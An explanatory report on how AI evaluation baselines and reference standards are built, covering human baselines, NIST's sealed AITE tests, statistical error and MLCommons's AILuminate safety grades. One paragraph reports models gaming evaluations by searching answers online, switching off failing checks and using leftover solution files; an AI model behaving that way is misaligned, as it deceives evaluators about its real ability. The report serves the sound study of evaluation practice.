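# Reference standards and baseline evaluations prepared before AI models are released

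## What evaluation baselines and reference standards are

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and its result is usually a single number. Evaluators interpret that number by comparing it with a baseline, which is the measured score of a group of people, an earlier model, or a control group working without AI. "Reference standard" is a wider term for anything fixed that evaluators measure a new model against, including test items with checked answers and scales with known units. Companies, universities and government institutes build much of this material before the new model exists.

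Suppose a model gets 62% on a test of 200 multiple-choice questions in chemistry. If each question has four options, blind guessing earns 25%, and a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer would have to know about 49% of the answers to reach 62%. With two options per question, guessing earns 50%, and the model would have to know only about 24%. The model would be roughly equal to working chemists if they average 60% on these questions, but far behind them if they average 95%. If the previous model scored 35%, the new score is a large improvement, but a rise from 60% is within the margin of error, which is about 7 points either way for a score of 62% on 200 questions. If the answer key is wrong for 30% of the questions, a model that answered everything correctly would score about 70%, so 62% would be close to the best result available.

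The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) also says in *Best Practice* (2026) that without a baseline, an evaluator cannot tell whether a score of 10% is strong or poor. The network's members are the European Union and nine national governments.

### Terms

The vocabulary is still unsettled. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on draft guidance for automated tests, including on which terms the field should standardise. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

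*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes *baselines* as reference points for comparing systems. One evaluation can have several. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, has two for every task: a deliberately weak submission that any serious attempt should beat, and the best attempt by a human expert. A *reference dataset* is a fixed set of test items, with checked answers or scoring rules, that evaluators use for every model. The 200 chemistry questions with their answer key would be one.

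A *reference model* is an existing model whose results evaluators use as a point of comparison for other models. For example, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, anchors its Capabilities Index by setting OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150 (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026, *Frontier Lag*). *Calibration* ties a test's raw scores to a scale with a known meaning. For instance, an evaluator who times experts on each task can convert the share of tasks solved into hours of skilled work.

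A *harness* is the software around a model during a test: its tools, memory handling, prompts and limits. The same model may fail a programming task when it can only write text, and pass when the harness lets it run its code and read the error messages. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) compare crediting the model for such a gain to concluding that a person has become more intelligent because they were given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, because developers often keep its inner workings private and its parts may be impossible to separate.

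*Contamination* occurs when a model's training data includes test items or their answers. A model trained on a chemistry test's answer key could score 95% without understanding chemistry any better. *Saturation* occurs when the best models' scores are too close together, usually near the maximum, to distinguish the models, as when five leading models all score between 96% and 98%. *Headroom* is the part of a test's difficulty range that is beyond the best current model. A best score of 62% leaves plenty of headroom if the other 38% of the questions are sound and hard, but hardly any if most of them are faulty.

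### What evaluators can prepare before a model exists

Evaluators can write test items, check the answers, test people on the items and set the scoring rules without access to a model. A developer or government can also commit in advance to a threshold for action, such as delaying a release if the model scores above the level of working specialists. NAAIMES describes preregistration as best practice. In its version, which goes beyond an analysis plan, evaluators document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start to set up the model.

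They cannot know where the new model's ability will fall, so the authors of a test have to guess how hard to make it. Nor can they settle the harness. The NAAIMES guidance separates the scoring of outputs, which should be the same for every model, from the way evaluators obtain those outputs, which may have to differ, because a prompt that suits one model can reveal little about another. Finding the right prompts and settings means experimenting on the finished model, and the experiments use up test items. NAAIMES suggests setting aside 2 to 5 items for exploration and 70–80% of the items for tuning, which leaves 20–30% for the score that evaluators report. On the chemistry test that would be 40 to 60 questions, and the margin of error on 62% would grow from 7 points to somewhere between 12 and 15. An author who wanted 200 questions behind the final score would have to write between about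 670 and 1,000. (NAAIMES calls its percentages a rule of thumb, and a very large test can spare a smaller share for tuning.)

Evaluators also discover some ways of exploiting the scorer only after running the evaluation. Models have raised their scores by searching for the answers online, switching off failing checks in programming tasks and finding solution files left in the test environment. Evaluators can block the exploits they know about by cutting internet access or isolating the environment, but they have to read the records of the runs to find new ones.

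An earlier model's result is a usable baseline only if later evaluators can repeat the test conditions, which papers seldom report. Gringras and Salahshoor looked at papers on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, and found that only 21.2% of the full texts disclosed whether reasoning was turned on.

### The trade-off

Early preparation saves time when a model comes out. Developers release models every few weeks or months, while an academic paper takes about a year, so a study started from scratch may describe a model that newer ones have already surpassed. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found that the median paper tested a model 10.45 points on Epoch's index below the best one available at the time of testing. For comparison, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points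 apart. The size of the gap is uncertain, because it falls to 3.52 points among the 746 papers that state when the testing took place. Gringras and Salahshoor also do not know why researchers chose the models they did. A ready-made test would shorten the delay, but it would not help researchers who lack access to the newest model.

Recording the human results and the threshold in advance also makes it harder for a developer to change the comparison after a disappointing or alarming score, for example by deciding that the model should have been compared with professors or students instead.

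However, a test prepared before a model's release may not suit that model. If its designers misjudge the difficulty, every new model scores near zero or near the maximum, and NAAIMES regards a test at either extreme as useless for comparing models. Test items may also leak, and researchers can expose them just by running the test. An audit by Balloccu and colleagues (2024), cited by Gringras and Salahshoor, counted roughly 4.7 million test items that studies of ChatGPT had exposed in about a year. Keeping questions or answers private lowers the risk.

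A test can also measure the wrong skill. The NAAIMES guidance warns that automatic grading leads evaluators to test what a machine can score easily rather than what they wanted to know. Burnell and colleagues see uneven effort in existing tests, which cover problem solving and world knowledge but leave large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). Preparing tests early probably makes this worse, because test designers choose skills by what seems important at the time.

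### How to make a sound human baseline

A human baseline is the performance of a described group of people, under stated conditions, on the same tasks as the model. Whom to test depends on the claim the evaluators want to make. Burnell and colleagues ask how a system compares with human cognition in general, so they propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. *TasteVal* concerns a professional skill, and it hired 24 people with research experience related to their tasks who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. It also paid each of them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before starting the task.

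Members of the public cost less. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used 424 people from Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and paid them £15 an hour for sessions averaging 53 minutes, or roughly £5,700 in all. For *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), which used elementary mathematics problems, the researchers recruited 195 Americans through Prolific and added a bonus of 10 cents for each item solved or graded correctly. Bonuses matter because bored participants perform worse, which makes the model look better by comparison. The researchers also required participants to have completed more than 50 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 99%. This filter keeps out careless participants, but it also selects practised test-takers, who may do better than the public they are meant to represent.

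People and models should be tested on the same items. *RAIL* (2026), a test of how AI models understand sound, could not test people on all of its roughly 6,000 items, so it drew 20 at random for each of 32 abilities and gave each of 24 participants 100 of the resulting 640. It then recomputed the models' scores on those 640 items alone. Otherwise, a difference between people's and models' scores could have come from a difference in the questions.

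Giving people and models equal tools is harder, because participants can now consult an AI model themselves. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* allowed calculators, disabled copying and pasting, and warned participants that using AI would lead to rejection. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* permitted internet searches and AI tools as long as participants did not rely on AI exclusively, so its "human" scores reflect an unknown amount of AI help. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same computing budget, time limit and AI coding assistant as the models, but required them to design the experiments and interpret the results unaided because it was testing those skills.

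Reporting only a percentile can hide the wide uncertainty that comes from a small sample. *Watson & Holmes* (2026), a benchmark of detective-style reasoning, tested five people on 37 questions. It estimated that GPT-5 was at the 98th percentile of human performance, with 95% confidence that it was at the 86th or higher. Another result, estimated at the 53rd percentile, had an interval from 0 to 91. Five scores are too few to locate a 98th percentile directly, so the figure must rest on an assumption about how human scores are distributed.

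*TasteVal* uses the best human attempt as its baseline, so the baseline depends partly on how many experts tried each task. There were at least two per task, and the best of five attempts will tend to beat the best of two. Burnell and colleagues prefer to compare systems with the 99th percentile of a sample because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Many papers do not quantify uncertainty at all. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

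### Wei and colleagues' review

In *Position*, the broadest examination of the practice, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue that human baselines are too loosely made and too poorly documented to support developers' and researchers' claims of "super-human" performance. They combined work on AI evaluation with the literature on measurement, including how psychologists, economists and political scientists compare groups of people. From this they derived recommendations for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline, condensed them into a checklist, and applied it to 115 human baselines from existing studies. A workshop version, *Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines* (2025), covered 113.

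They concluded that most of the comparisons were not very trustworthy. The plain-language summary of *Position* singles out studies that tested too few people and studies in which people and models were doing different tasks. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-authored, describes the failings in similar terms and adds two more, samples made up of whoever was easy to recruit and results with no statement of uncertainty. This kind of checklist can score only what authors reported, a limit that Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge for their own. A careful baseline described in too little detail may therefore look as bad as a careless one, although readers have no basis for trusting it either.

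Wei and colleagues intend the checklist for people planning a baseline as well as for reviewers. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, has similar requirements for developers. They should report how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them, what resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. A developer with no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or unfeasible and offer another reference point, such as earlier models' scores or a documented expert judgment.

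### The choice of human population

None of these rules specifies which humans "human level" refers to. Romero and colleagues propose the whole population of the world. They start from tests with published human results, including PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, and TIMSS, which tests schoolchildren in mathematics and science. They give a language model each question, its success rate in the original sample, and a description of who took the test, and ask it to estimate what share of all living people would answer correctly. They then convert this estimate, *p*, into a difficulty level. With a base of 10, the formula is L = −log₁₀(*p*), so a question that one in ten people can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a hundred can answer is at level 2. For example, 19% of the students correctly answered a PISA question about walking speed, which would put it at level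 0.72. If the model estimated the world's rate at 5%, the level would rise to 1.30.

One paper set out to place questions from different tests, and the AI models that answer them, on one scale. It also found that a step on an existing set of difficulty rubrics does not mean the same thing for every skill. One step up made success on a question about 32 times rarer when the difficulty came from the volume of work, 5 times rarer when it came from knowledge, and only 1.6 times rarer when it came from comprehension. These figures depend on a language model's estimates of worldwide success rates.

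That dependence is the main objection. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so the researchers checked the method on a smaller problem, asking language models to infer a test's overall results from those of one subgroup. On ICAR, a public-domain test of reasoning, this worked well, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.98 and smaller errors than the subgroup's raw results gave. On TIMSS, the five models' correlations were only 0.53 to 0.71, whereas the raw results of single countries correlated with the overall results at 0.83 on average. The comparison is rough because the 0.83 is an average over countries, while the models' figures pool all their predictions. Still, assuming that one country's results held everywhere would probably have ranked the questions better than the models did.

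The failures were also uneven. The correlation was about 0.59 in one cluster of countries, which included the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02, or essentially zero, in another that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia. Romero and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is sensitive to "cultural distance" and degrades predictably. They concede in their impact statement that the scale may build in particular cultural or educational norms, because the language models behind it lean towards Western and English-speaking countries. But the extrapolation is meant to reach beyond Western samples, and it fails where it is most needed. Finland's place in the second cluster also suggests that distance from the English-speaking world is only part of the explanation, and Romero and colleagues themselves point to differences in curriculum. Findings from a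 related use of language models give further reason for caution. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares AI agents acting as experimental participants with real human results, and reports that the agents can miss an effect, reverse it or distort its size.

Even with perfect estimates, researchers would still have to choose which people define "human level". The world's population includes infants and people with cognitive decline, so Romero and colleagues note that an AI system may reach its level more easily than that of healthy, educated adults. They respond that the population only sets the unit, much as the metre does for length, and that any narrower group can then be placed on the scale. Placing a group still requires results from real people, and Romero and colleagues found few tests that publish answers to each question along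 with details about who gave them.

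## Sealed test data held by a government laboratory: NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST, the US federal laboratory for measurement, launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). It tests AI models on datasets that NIST withholds from developers to prevent them from training models on the data. The programme follows a practice NIST has developed since the 1980s, in which many teams attempt the same task on the same data and a neutral body scores the results.

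### Earlier common tests

In 1987 the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST the following year, began testing speech recognition systems for DARPA, the US military's research agency. DARPA was paying several teams to work on the problem. The teams all received the same recordings, and the bureau scored their transcripts by the same rules. Otherwise DARPA would have had to compare error rates that each team had measured on recordings it chose itself.

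NIST and DARPA extended the method to search software in 1992, when they sponsored the first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Participants searched a shared collection of documents and sent NIST ranked lists of results. Assessors judged only the documents near the top of those lists, because the collection was too large to read in full. The answer key therefore depended on which systems took part, and a system built later got no credit for finding a relevant document that the earlier ones had all missed.

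Participants in these programmes processed the test data on their own computers. NIST's later *ActEV TRECVID Evaluation Plan*, for software that detects activities in surveillance video, let teams submit a program for NIST to run on sequestered data on its own hardware. NIST would then post the score on a public leaderboard.

### From submission to published score

AITE applies this arrangement to AI models. The programme's road map (NIST, 2026) describes two ways to take part. A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a meaningful task to perform on it, and learns how leading models handle its problem without having to build a test itself. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. Anyone who accepts the participation agreement and the rules may join.

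NIST tests models in the order they arrive, as capacity allows. It gives each model the test inputs, compares the outputs with the hidden labels and calculates the score. It then publishes the model's name, the dataset, the task, the metric, the score and a measure of uncertainty. According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, the website will also identify the submitting organisations, and NIST will update its summary reports at least once a year. NIST treats the submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for government information that is sensitive but not classified.

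The road map has four phases. In the first, NIST will accept a very limited number of further tests and models while it practises working with outside organisations. It will accept a small number in the second phase, with more variety in the tasks, and a large number in the third. The fourth phase is continuous growth, and NIST eventually wants an automated system with hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. The road map includes no budget and no dates for the phases, which depend on capacity and on how many organisations take part.

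The programme started with three tests and results from one model, which NIST calls "Example Model 1" and describes only as an open-source model released in autumn 2025. NIST's *AITE Test Results* still listed only this model in mid-August 2026. NIST assembled the three datasets in April 2026, so the results did not yet include a model newer than the tests.

### The first three tests

The first test concerns quantum dots, tiny structures that trap individual electrons and may become components of quantum computers. Physicists tune them by adjusting voltages and reading a charge stability diagram, a map of how the device's electrical response changes. The model receives a small patch of a diagram and must give the probabilities that it shows no dot, a single dot or a double dot. The test contains 641 images. An algorithm based on established physics labeled them, and four experts independently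 inspected all the labels (NIST, 2026).

For each image, NIST squares the difference between each of the model's three probabilities and the corresponding label, then averages the squares. If the label is (0, 1, 0) and the model gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the error is (0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01) / 3, or about 0.05. A model that gave each option a probability of one third for every image would score 0.22 at worst. Example Model 1 scored 0.27, which is worse, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 0.30. It may still have been able to read many of the diagrams, because the metric penalises unjustified confidence as well as mistakes. If all the labels are certain, a model that always puts its whole probability on one option and is right about 60% of the time also scores 0.27.

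In the genomics test, the model sees an image of DNA sequencing data and a list of variants, which are places where a genome differs from a reference, and must decide whether the list is entirely correct. The specification from NIST (2026) describes 10,000 images, chosen from difficult regions because most of the genome contains no variants. The score is the average of two error rates, how often the model accepts a faulty list and how often it rejects a correct one, so lower is better. Random guessing gives 0.50 on average, as does always giving the same answer. Example Model 1 scored 0.56, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.57, which is worse than chance.

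The third test asks whether three frames from a video show a public safety event. Its 3,000 sets of frames come from scripted videos, mostly filmed at a distance, which human annotators watched and labelled. NIST (2026) counts a false alarm as 20 times as costly as a missed event and assumes that events occur in 1% of cases. It then rescales the cost so that a model that never raises an alarm scores 1:

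score = miss rate + 1,980 × false-alarm rate

The factor of 1,980 is 20 × 0.99 / 0.01. It penalizes false alarms very heavily, since a single one among the 3,000 sets adds at least 0.66 to the score. NIST justifies penalizing false alarms by the time dispatchers would spend reviewing the images, but it does not explain why it treats a false alarm as 20 times as bad as a miss. This is surprising because the test's introduction mentions loss of life when responders fail to act. If a miss were treated as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the factor would be 4.95.

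Example Model 1 scored 0.069 on this test, but the results page does not state whether that score is rescaled. It probably is, because the specification calls the rescaled version the final metric. In that case, the model raised no false alarms and missed about 7% of the events, which is an excellent result. Without rescaling, a model that never raises an alarm scores 0.01, so 0.069 would be almost seven times worse than doing nothing.

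None of the three specifications includes a human baseline, so although readers can compare the scores with guessing, as above, they cannot compare them with the work of a physicist, a geneticist or an emergency dispatcher. NIST describes all three tasks as basic and plans to add harder ones as models improve, instead of trying to predict years ahead how capable models will be. However, scores on the new tasks will not be comparable with scores on the old ones.

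### Benefits and costs of secrecy

Sealing the data protects a test from the most direct kind of contamination and lets organisations contribute material they could not publish. Max Fenkell, head of policy at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, makes a similar case in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. He argues that governments need their own tests because models overfit to widely distributed ones, improving their scores without a matching gain in ability. Scale AI builds such tests and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound.

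The protection has gaps. A data provider knows its own dataset, so the data is not hidden from the developer when the provider submits its own models. The model also has to run inside the closed environment, because a developer that ran it on its own servers would receive every test item. Companies may be reluctant to hand over their most valuable models on those terms. Scores also reveal a little about the hidden data. Unless NIST limited resubmissions, a developer could submit many versions of a model and advertise the one that did best on those particular items.

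The main drawback of sealing the data is that outsiders cannot look for mistakes. The genomics score was reliably worse than chance, which could mean that the model misreads the images in a consistent way, or could result from a misleading prompt, reversed labels or a fault in how the scoring software reads the answers. If the test were public, any geneticist could open a few dozen items and find out. Only NIST and the data provider can do so here, and NIST has published the score without an explanation. NIST's checks on the labels were also uneven. Four experts looked at every quantum dot diagram, but in the genomics test, which relies on a previously validated method, an expert only spot-checked the new data.

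A sealed test also makes it hard to find out the best a model can do. NIST uses a fixed prompt for the quantum dot and video tests, and developers have no items on which to try other wordings, so a low score may partly reflect a badly suited prompt. NIST could reduce both problems by releasing some practice items and letting independent experts inspect the rest under its confidentiality rules.

Participation in AITE is voluntary, and NIST publishes the results of every submitted system. Developers that expect a poor score therefore have a reason not to take part, and the leaderboard may come to show the models whose developers expected them to score well. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, separately tests some models before release under agreements with their developers (Edwards, 2026,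 *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*).

On the programme's website, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST also warns readers not to expect similar performance on new data and tasks, because the programme has so few of them. NIST hopes that having many datasets will eventually allow some generalisation, but only in some circumstances.

### Accuracy on a test and generalised accuracy

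*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) sets out what is required to generalise from a test's questions to similar new ones. It distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a test, while *generalised accuracy* is its performance on all the potential items similar to those in the test.

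Suppose a model always solves 50 of a test's 100 items and never solves the other 50. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%. Repeating the test would give 50% again, so the standard error, which measures how much an estimate typically varies between repetitions, is zero. But if the test's author had written a different 100 items of the same kind, the model might have solved 46 or 55. With each solved item scored as 1 and each unsolved item as 0, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Dividing this by the square root of the number of items gives 0.5 / √100 = 0.05. As an estimate of generalised accuracy, the 50% therefore has a standard error of 5 percentage points and a 95% interval from roughly 40% to 60%.

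Now take a second model that has an even chance of solving each of the 100 items every time it tries. It also averages 50%, but its score on the same test changes from run to run, with a standard error of 5 points. Running each item ten times reduces this to 0.5 / √1,000, or about 1.6 points. Repetition does nothing for the first model, whose uncertainty comes entirely from the choice of items. The general formula for the variance, the square of the standard error, has a term for each source:

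variance of generalised accuracy = (B + W / k) / n

Here *n* is the number of items, *k* is the number of runs per item, *B* is the variance between items in the model's chance of success, and *W* is the average variance between runs on the same item. The first model has *B* = 0.25 and *W* = 0, and the second has *B* = 0 and *W* = 0.25. For benchmark accuracy the items are fixed, so *B* drops out, leaving W / (kn).

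This affects how evaluators rank models. If another model always solved 55 of the 100 items, it would certainly be better than the first model on this test. But if there were about 50 items that one model solved and the other didn't, the 5-point gap would have a standard error of about 7 points as an estimate of the gap on similar items, so it would be weak evidence that the second model would score higher on a new version of the test. NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, notes that some pairs of real models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

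Keller and colleagues also tried a method that other sciences use widely, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives each language model an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *d*, and relates them to the probability *p* of a correct answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. The chance rises to 73% if its ability is 1 higher than the difficulty, and to 88% if it is 2 higher. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a population of questions, so it can estimate performance on questions that nobody has written.

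Keller and colleagues applied the mixed model to 22 leading language models on three public tests: GPQA-Diamond (expert-level science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (many kinds of reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, it gave similar estimates of generalised accuracy to simple averaging, but with narrower intervals. The extra precision depends on additional assumptions about the questions, some of which evaluators can check, and NIST claims it only for statistical models that fit the data well.

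The method also separates variation between repeated runs of the same question from variation between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. Compared with the logic problems, the models answered the table problems more consistently when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore improve the precision of the logic score more than that of the table score, while extra questions would have the opposite effect.

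GPQA-Diamond's difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models. NIST suggests that different questions may be difficult for people and for language models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. This matters for tests prepared in advance because experts' judgment of difficulty was a poor guide to where the models would fail.

The difficulty estimates can also expose faulty questions, such as one that the strongest models fail and the weakest pass. NIST could use this to check sealed questions without showing them to anyone, but it would need results from many models, and AITE began with one model.

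AITE calculates its published intervals by bootstrapping, which means redrawing the results at random many times and measuring how much the score changes. If NIST redraws individual images, the interval for the quantum dot test applies to similar images as well as the 641 in the set. The interval may be too narrow if many image patches come from the same diagram and so resemble one another. It does not apply to other tasks in quantum physics or to other sciences.

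### The draft guidance on automated tests

NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, is broader and less technical. CAISI wrote it mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems, and following it is voluntary. The draft's three parts cover defining the objectives and selecting tests, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. It leaves other kinds of evaluation to later guidelines. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. The guide NAAIMES issued in July still linked to the initial draft.

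One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), argues that the draft focuses too much on accuracy and that evaluators should also measure reliability. It divides reliability into four parts: whether a system behaves the same way each time, whether it copes with small changes in wording or conditions, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do.

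The two models in the example above illustrate their case. Both have an accuracy of 50%, but users can learn which tasks the first one fails, whereas they can't predict when the second will fail. The draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and they used five per task in their study of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They found accuracy had risen steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability had improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary because they rest on a limited set of tests.

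Errors in a test can distort measures of reliability even more than measures of accuracy. The researchers found this with τ-bench, a public test in which AI agents handle customer-service requests. When the answer key was wrong, agents that had solved a task looked overconfident. Almost all the agents predicted their own failures better on a subset without the known grading errors. Outside researchers could not repeat that check on AITE's sealed items, so they would have to rely on NIST to find any errors.

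## Earlier models as the yardstick: AILuminate's safety grades and the EU's reference models

AILuminate tests how often an AI chatbot gives dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. MLCommons, the consortium of companies and universities behind it, grades each system by comparing it with existing models, whereas NIST publishes its AITE scores without a baseline. Government institutes also compare new models with earlier ones in pre-release tests. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lets a developer skip some safety checks if a new model is no riskier than an earlier one.

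### How MLCommons built AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit founded in 2020, grew out of a group that ran speed tests for AI systems. In 2024 it released a trial version of its safety test, version 0.5. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) reports that the test's developers found problems that could give users a false sense of safety, and that more than 100 researchers and engineers then worked to fix them for version 1.0.

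*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test designed by a working group that anyone could join and that made decisions by consensus. MLCommons's contractors were mainly responsible for business and infrastructure. MLCommons maintains the test with the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit that develops open-source tools for testing AI. Companies sponsored the work and could have their own systems included in the first results. Ghosh and colleagues do not name the sponsors or give the cost. Employees of Google, Meta and NVIDIA are among the paper's authors, so companies that sell AI systems helped write the rules for grading them. Their involvement makes the industry more likely to accept the test, but it also gives these companies a say in how strict it is.

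The test covers 12 categories of hazard. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons. Five are nonphysical: nonviolent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy violations, and intellectual property violations. The other two, sexual content and specialised advice, are hazards only in some settings. A chatbot may describe a violent crime or a weapon, but may not enable, encourage or endorse committing the crime or making the weapon. Medical, legal, financial and election advice passes as long as it comes with a disclaimer, even if it is wrong.

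MLCommons hired three suppliers from more than 25 candidates to write the prompts. It randomly drew two sets of 12,000 prompts from the same pool, one for official grading and one for developers to practise on. Each set has 1,000 prompts per category. Some prompts represent users who ask directly for harmful help, and others represent users who try a simple trick, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. None represents an expert who keeps adapting the attack to the chatbot's replies.

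The official set is confidential. MLCommons describes the practice set as public on its website, but Ghosh and colleagues report that only 10% of it is freely available and that developers must request the rest. MLCommons's secrecy is looser than NIST's because MLCommons tested some systems through online interfaces, which sent the hidden prompts through servers outside its control. It keeps more prompts in reserve and can rotate them into the official set. If a system did much worse on the new prompts than on the old ones, its developer might have tuned it to the old ones.

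### The grading rule

MLCommons divides the percentage of a system's responses that violate MLCommons's rules by the percentage for a reference system. To set the reference, it considers models with fewer than 15 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and relatively open weights, which others can download and run. It takes the two that do best on the test and uses the worse of their scores as the reference. MLCommons repeats this for each hazard category.

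Using the worse score guarantees that at least two freely available models earn a grade of Good or higher, and it prevents a single exceptional model from setting the standard. If the best two models give 90 and 120 violating responses, the reference is 120. A new model that gave 10 would lower the reference to 90.

The table applies the grading rule to the 12,000 official prompts, with invented figures for the reference.

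| Grade | Rule | Violating responses if the reference gives 120 | Violating responses if the reference gives 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of responses violate the rules | 0–12 | 0–12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference's rate | 13–60 | 13–30 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's rate | 61–179 | 31–89 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 but less than 3 times the reference's rate | 180–359 | 90–179 |
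| Poor | At least 3 times the reference's rate | 360 or more | 180 or more |

Suppose a new system gives 300 violating responses, or 2.5% of its total. If the reference gives 120, the ratio is 300 / 120 = 2.5 and the grade is Fair. Developers then release safer small models, and the reference falls to 60. The ratio rises to 5 and the grade drops to Poor, although the system's answers have not changed.

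The moving standard keeps the grades useful as the field improves. If MLCommons had defined Good as less than 2% violating responses, nearly every system might eventually have qualified, and the grade would no longer have helped buyers choose between them. MLCommons can also make the prompts harder without redesigning the scale, since harder prompts would raise the reference's violation rate too. The standard is achievable, because two fairly small models have already met it.

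However, a buyer can't tell from a relative grade how safe a system is. With a reference of 120, a system that violates the rules in almost 1.5% of cases is still graded Good. If every small open model were dangerous, a dangerous system could be graded Good. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, which requires at least 99.9% of responses to be safe, and it is measured only on MLCommons's own prompts.

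The grade also does not measure usefulness. A chatbot that refused every request would be graded Excellent. MLCommons may exclude developers who tune a system to refuse the test's topics, but refusing harmless questions does not lower the score. The reference models' scores may also be partly due to a lack of ability. In a pilot test that combined images with text, Ghosh and colleagues found that some open models seemed safe only because they had misunderstood the request. If small models do the same with text alone, the reference scores are partly a result of those misunderstandings.

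The same system can be Fair under one version of the test and Poor under the next, so a grade means little without a version number. MLCommons requires anyone who publishes a grade to include the version, and to state that grades from retired versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". The advertised system must also have the same weights, instructions and safety filters as the tested one. Breaking these rules can lead to a permanent ban. A version number lets a buyer avoid comparing grades that rest on different references, but the buyer would learn more if both percentages appeared beside the grade, such as 2.5% for the system and 1% for the reference.

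### Errors by the judging models

MLCommons uses a group of language models to judge the 12,000 responses from each system, and people check a small share of the verdicts. Having people judge every response would be slow and hard to repeat, and a single model might favour systems made by its own developer. Some of the judges are open models that MLCommons trained further for this task, while others are general-purpose models with detailed instructions. MLCommons does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their verdicts, because a developer could otherwise filter its chatbot's answers with the same judges and get a perfect score without making the chatbot perfectly safe.

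To train the judges, MLCommons had three people label each response in a sample and took the majority's verdict as correct. It can also adjust how strict each judge is. A judge gives a probability *p* to each of the two verdicts, safe and unsafe, and MLCommons measures the judge's uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities:

H = −Σ *p* log(*p*)

With natural logarithms, a judge that assigns 99% probability to its verdict has an entropy of about 0.06, and one that assigns 60% has about 0.67. MLCommons can set an entropy threshold and, for example, count a "safe" verdict as "unsafe" if the judge's entropy is above it.

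Judges can err by passing a response that breaks the rules or by flagging one that is acceptable. Ghosh and colleagues prioritized avoiding the first error, so their judges flag many acceptable responses. The researchers consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. However, their discussion of grading does not state how often either error occurs, so readers can't calculate how far a given grade might be off.

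Ghosh and colleagues argue that the bias has much less effect on the grades because the same judges score the reference. But false alarms add roughly the same number of violations to both counts, which pulls the ratio towards 1. Suppose the reference really gives 60 violating responses and a new system gives 240. The true ratio is 4, which should earn a grade of Poor. If the judges catch every violation but also flag 1% of the acceptable responses, they count about 179 for the reference and 358 for the new system. The ratio falls to 2, and the system is graded Fair.

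At the same error rate, even a perfectly safe system would miss the Excellent grade unless people reviewed the flagged responses and corrected the count. The judges would flag 120 of its responses, ten times the limit of 12. Awarding the grade reliably would therefore require a false-alarm rate well below 0.1%.

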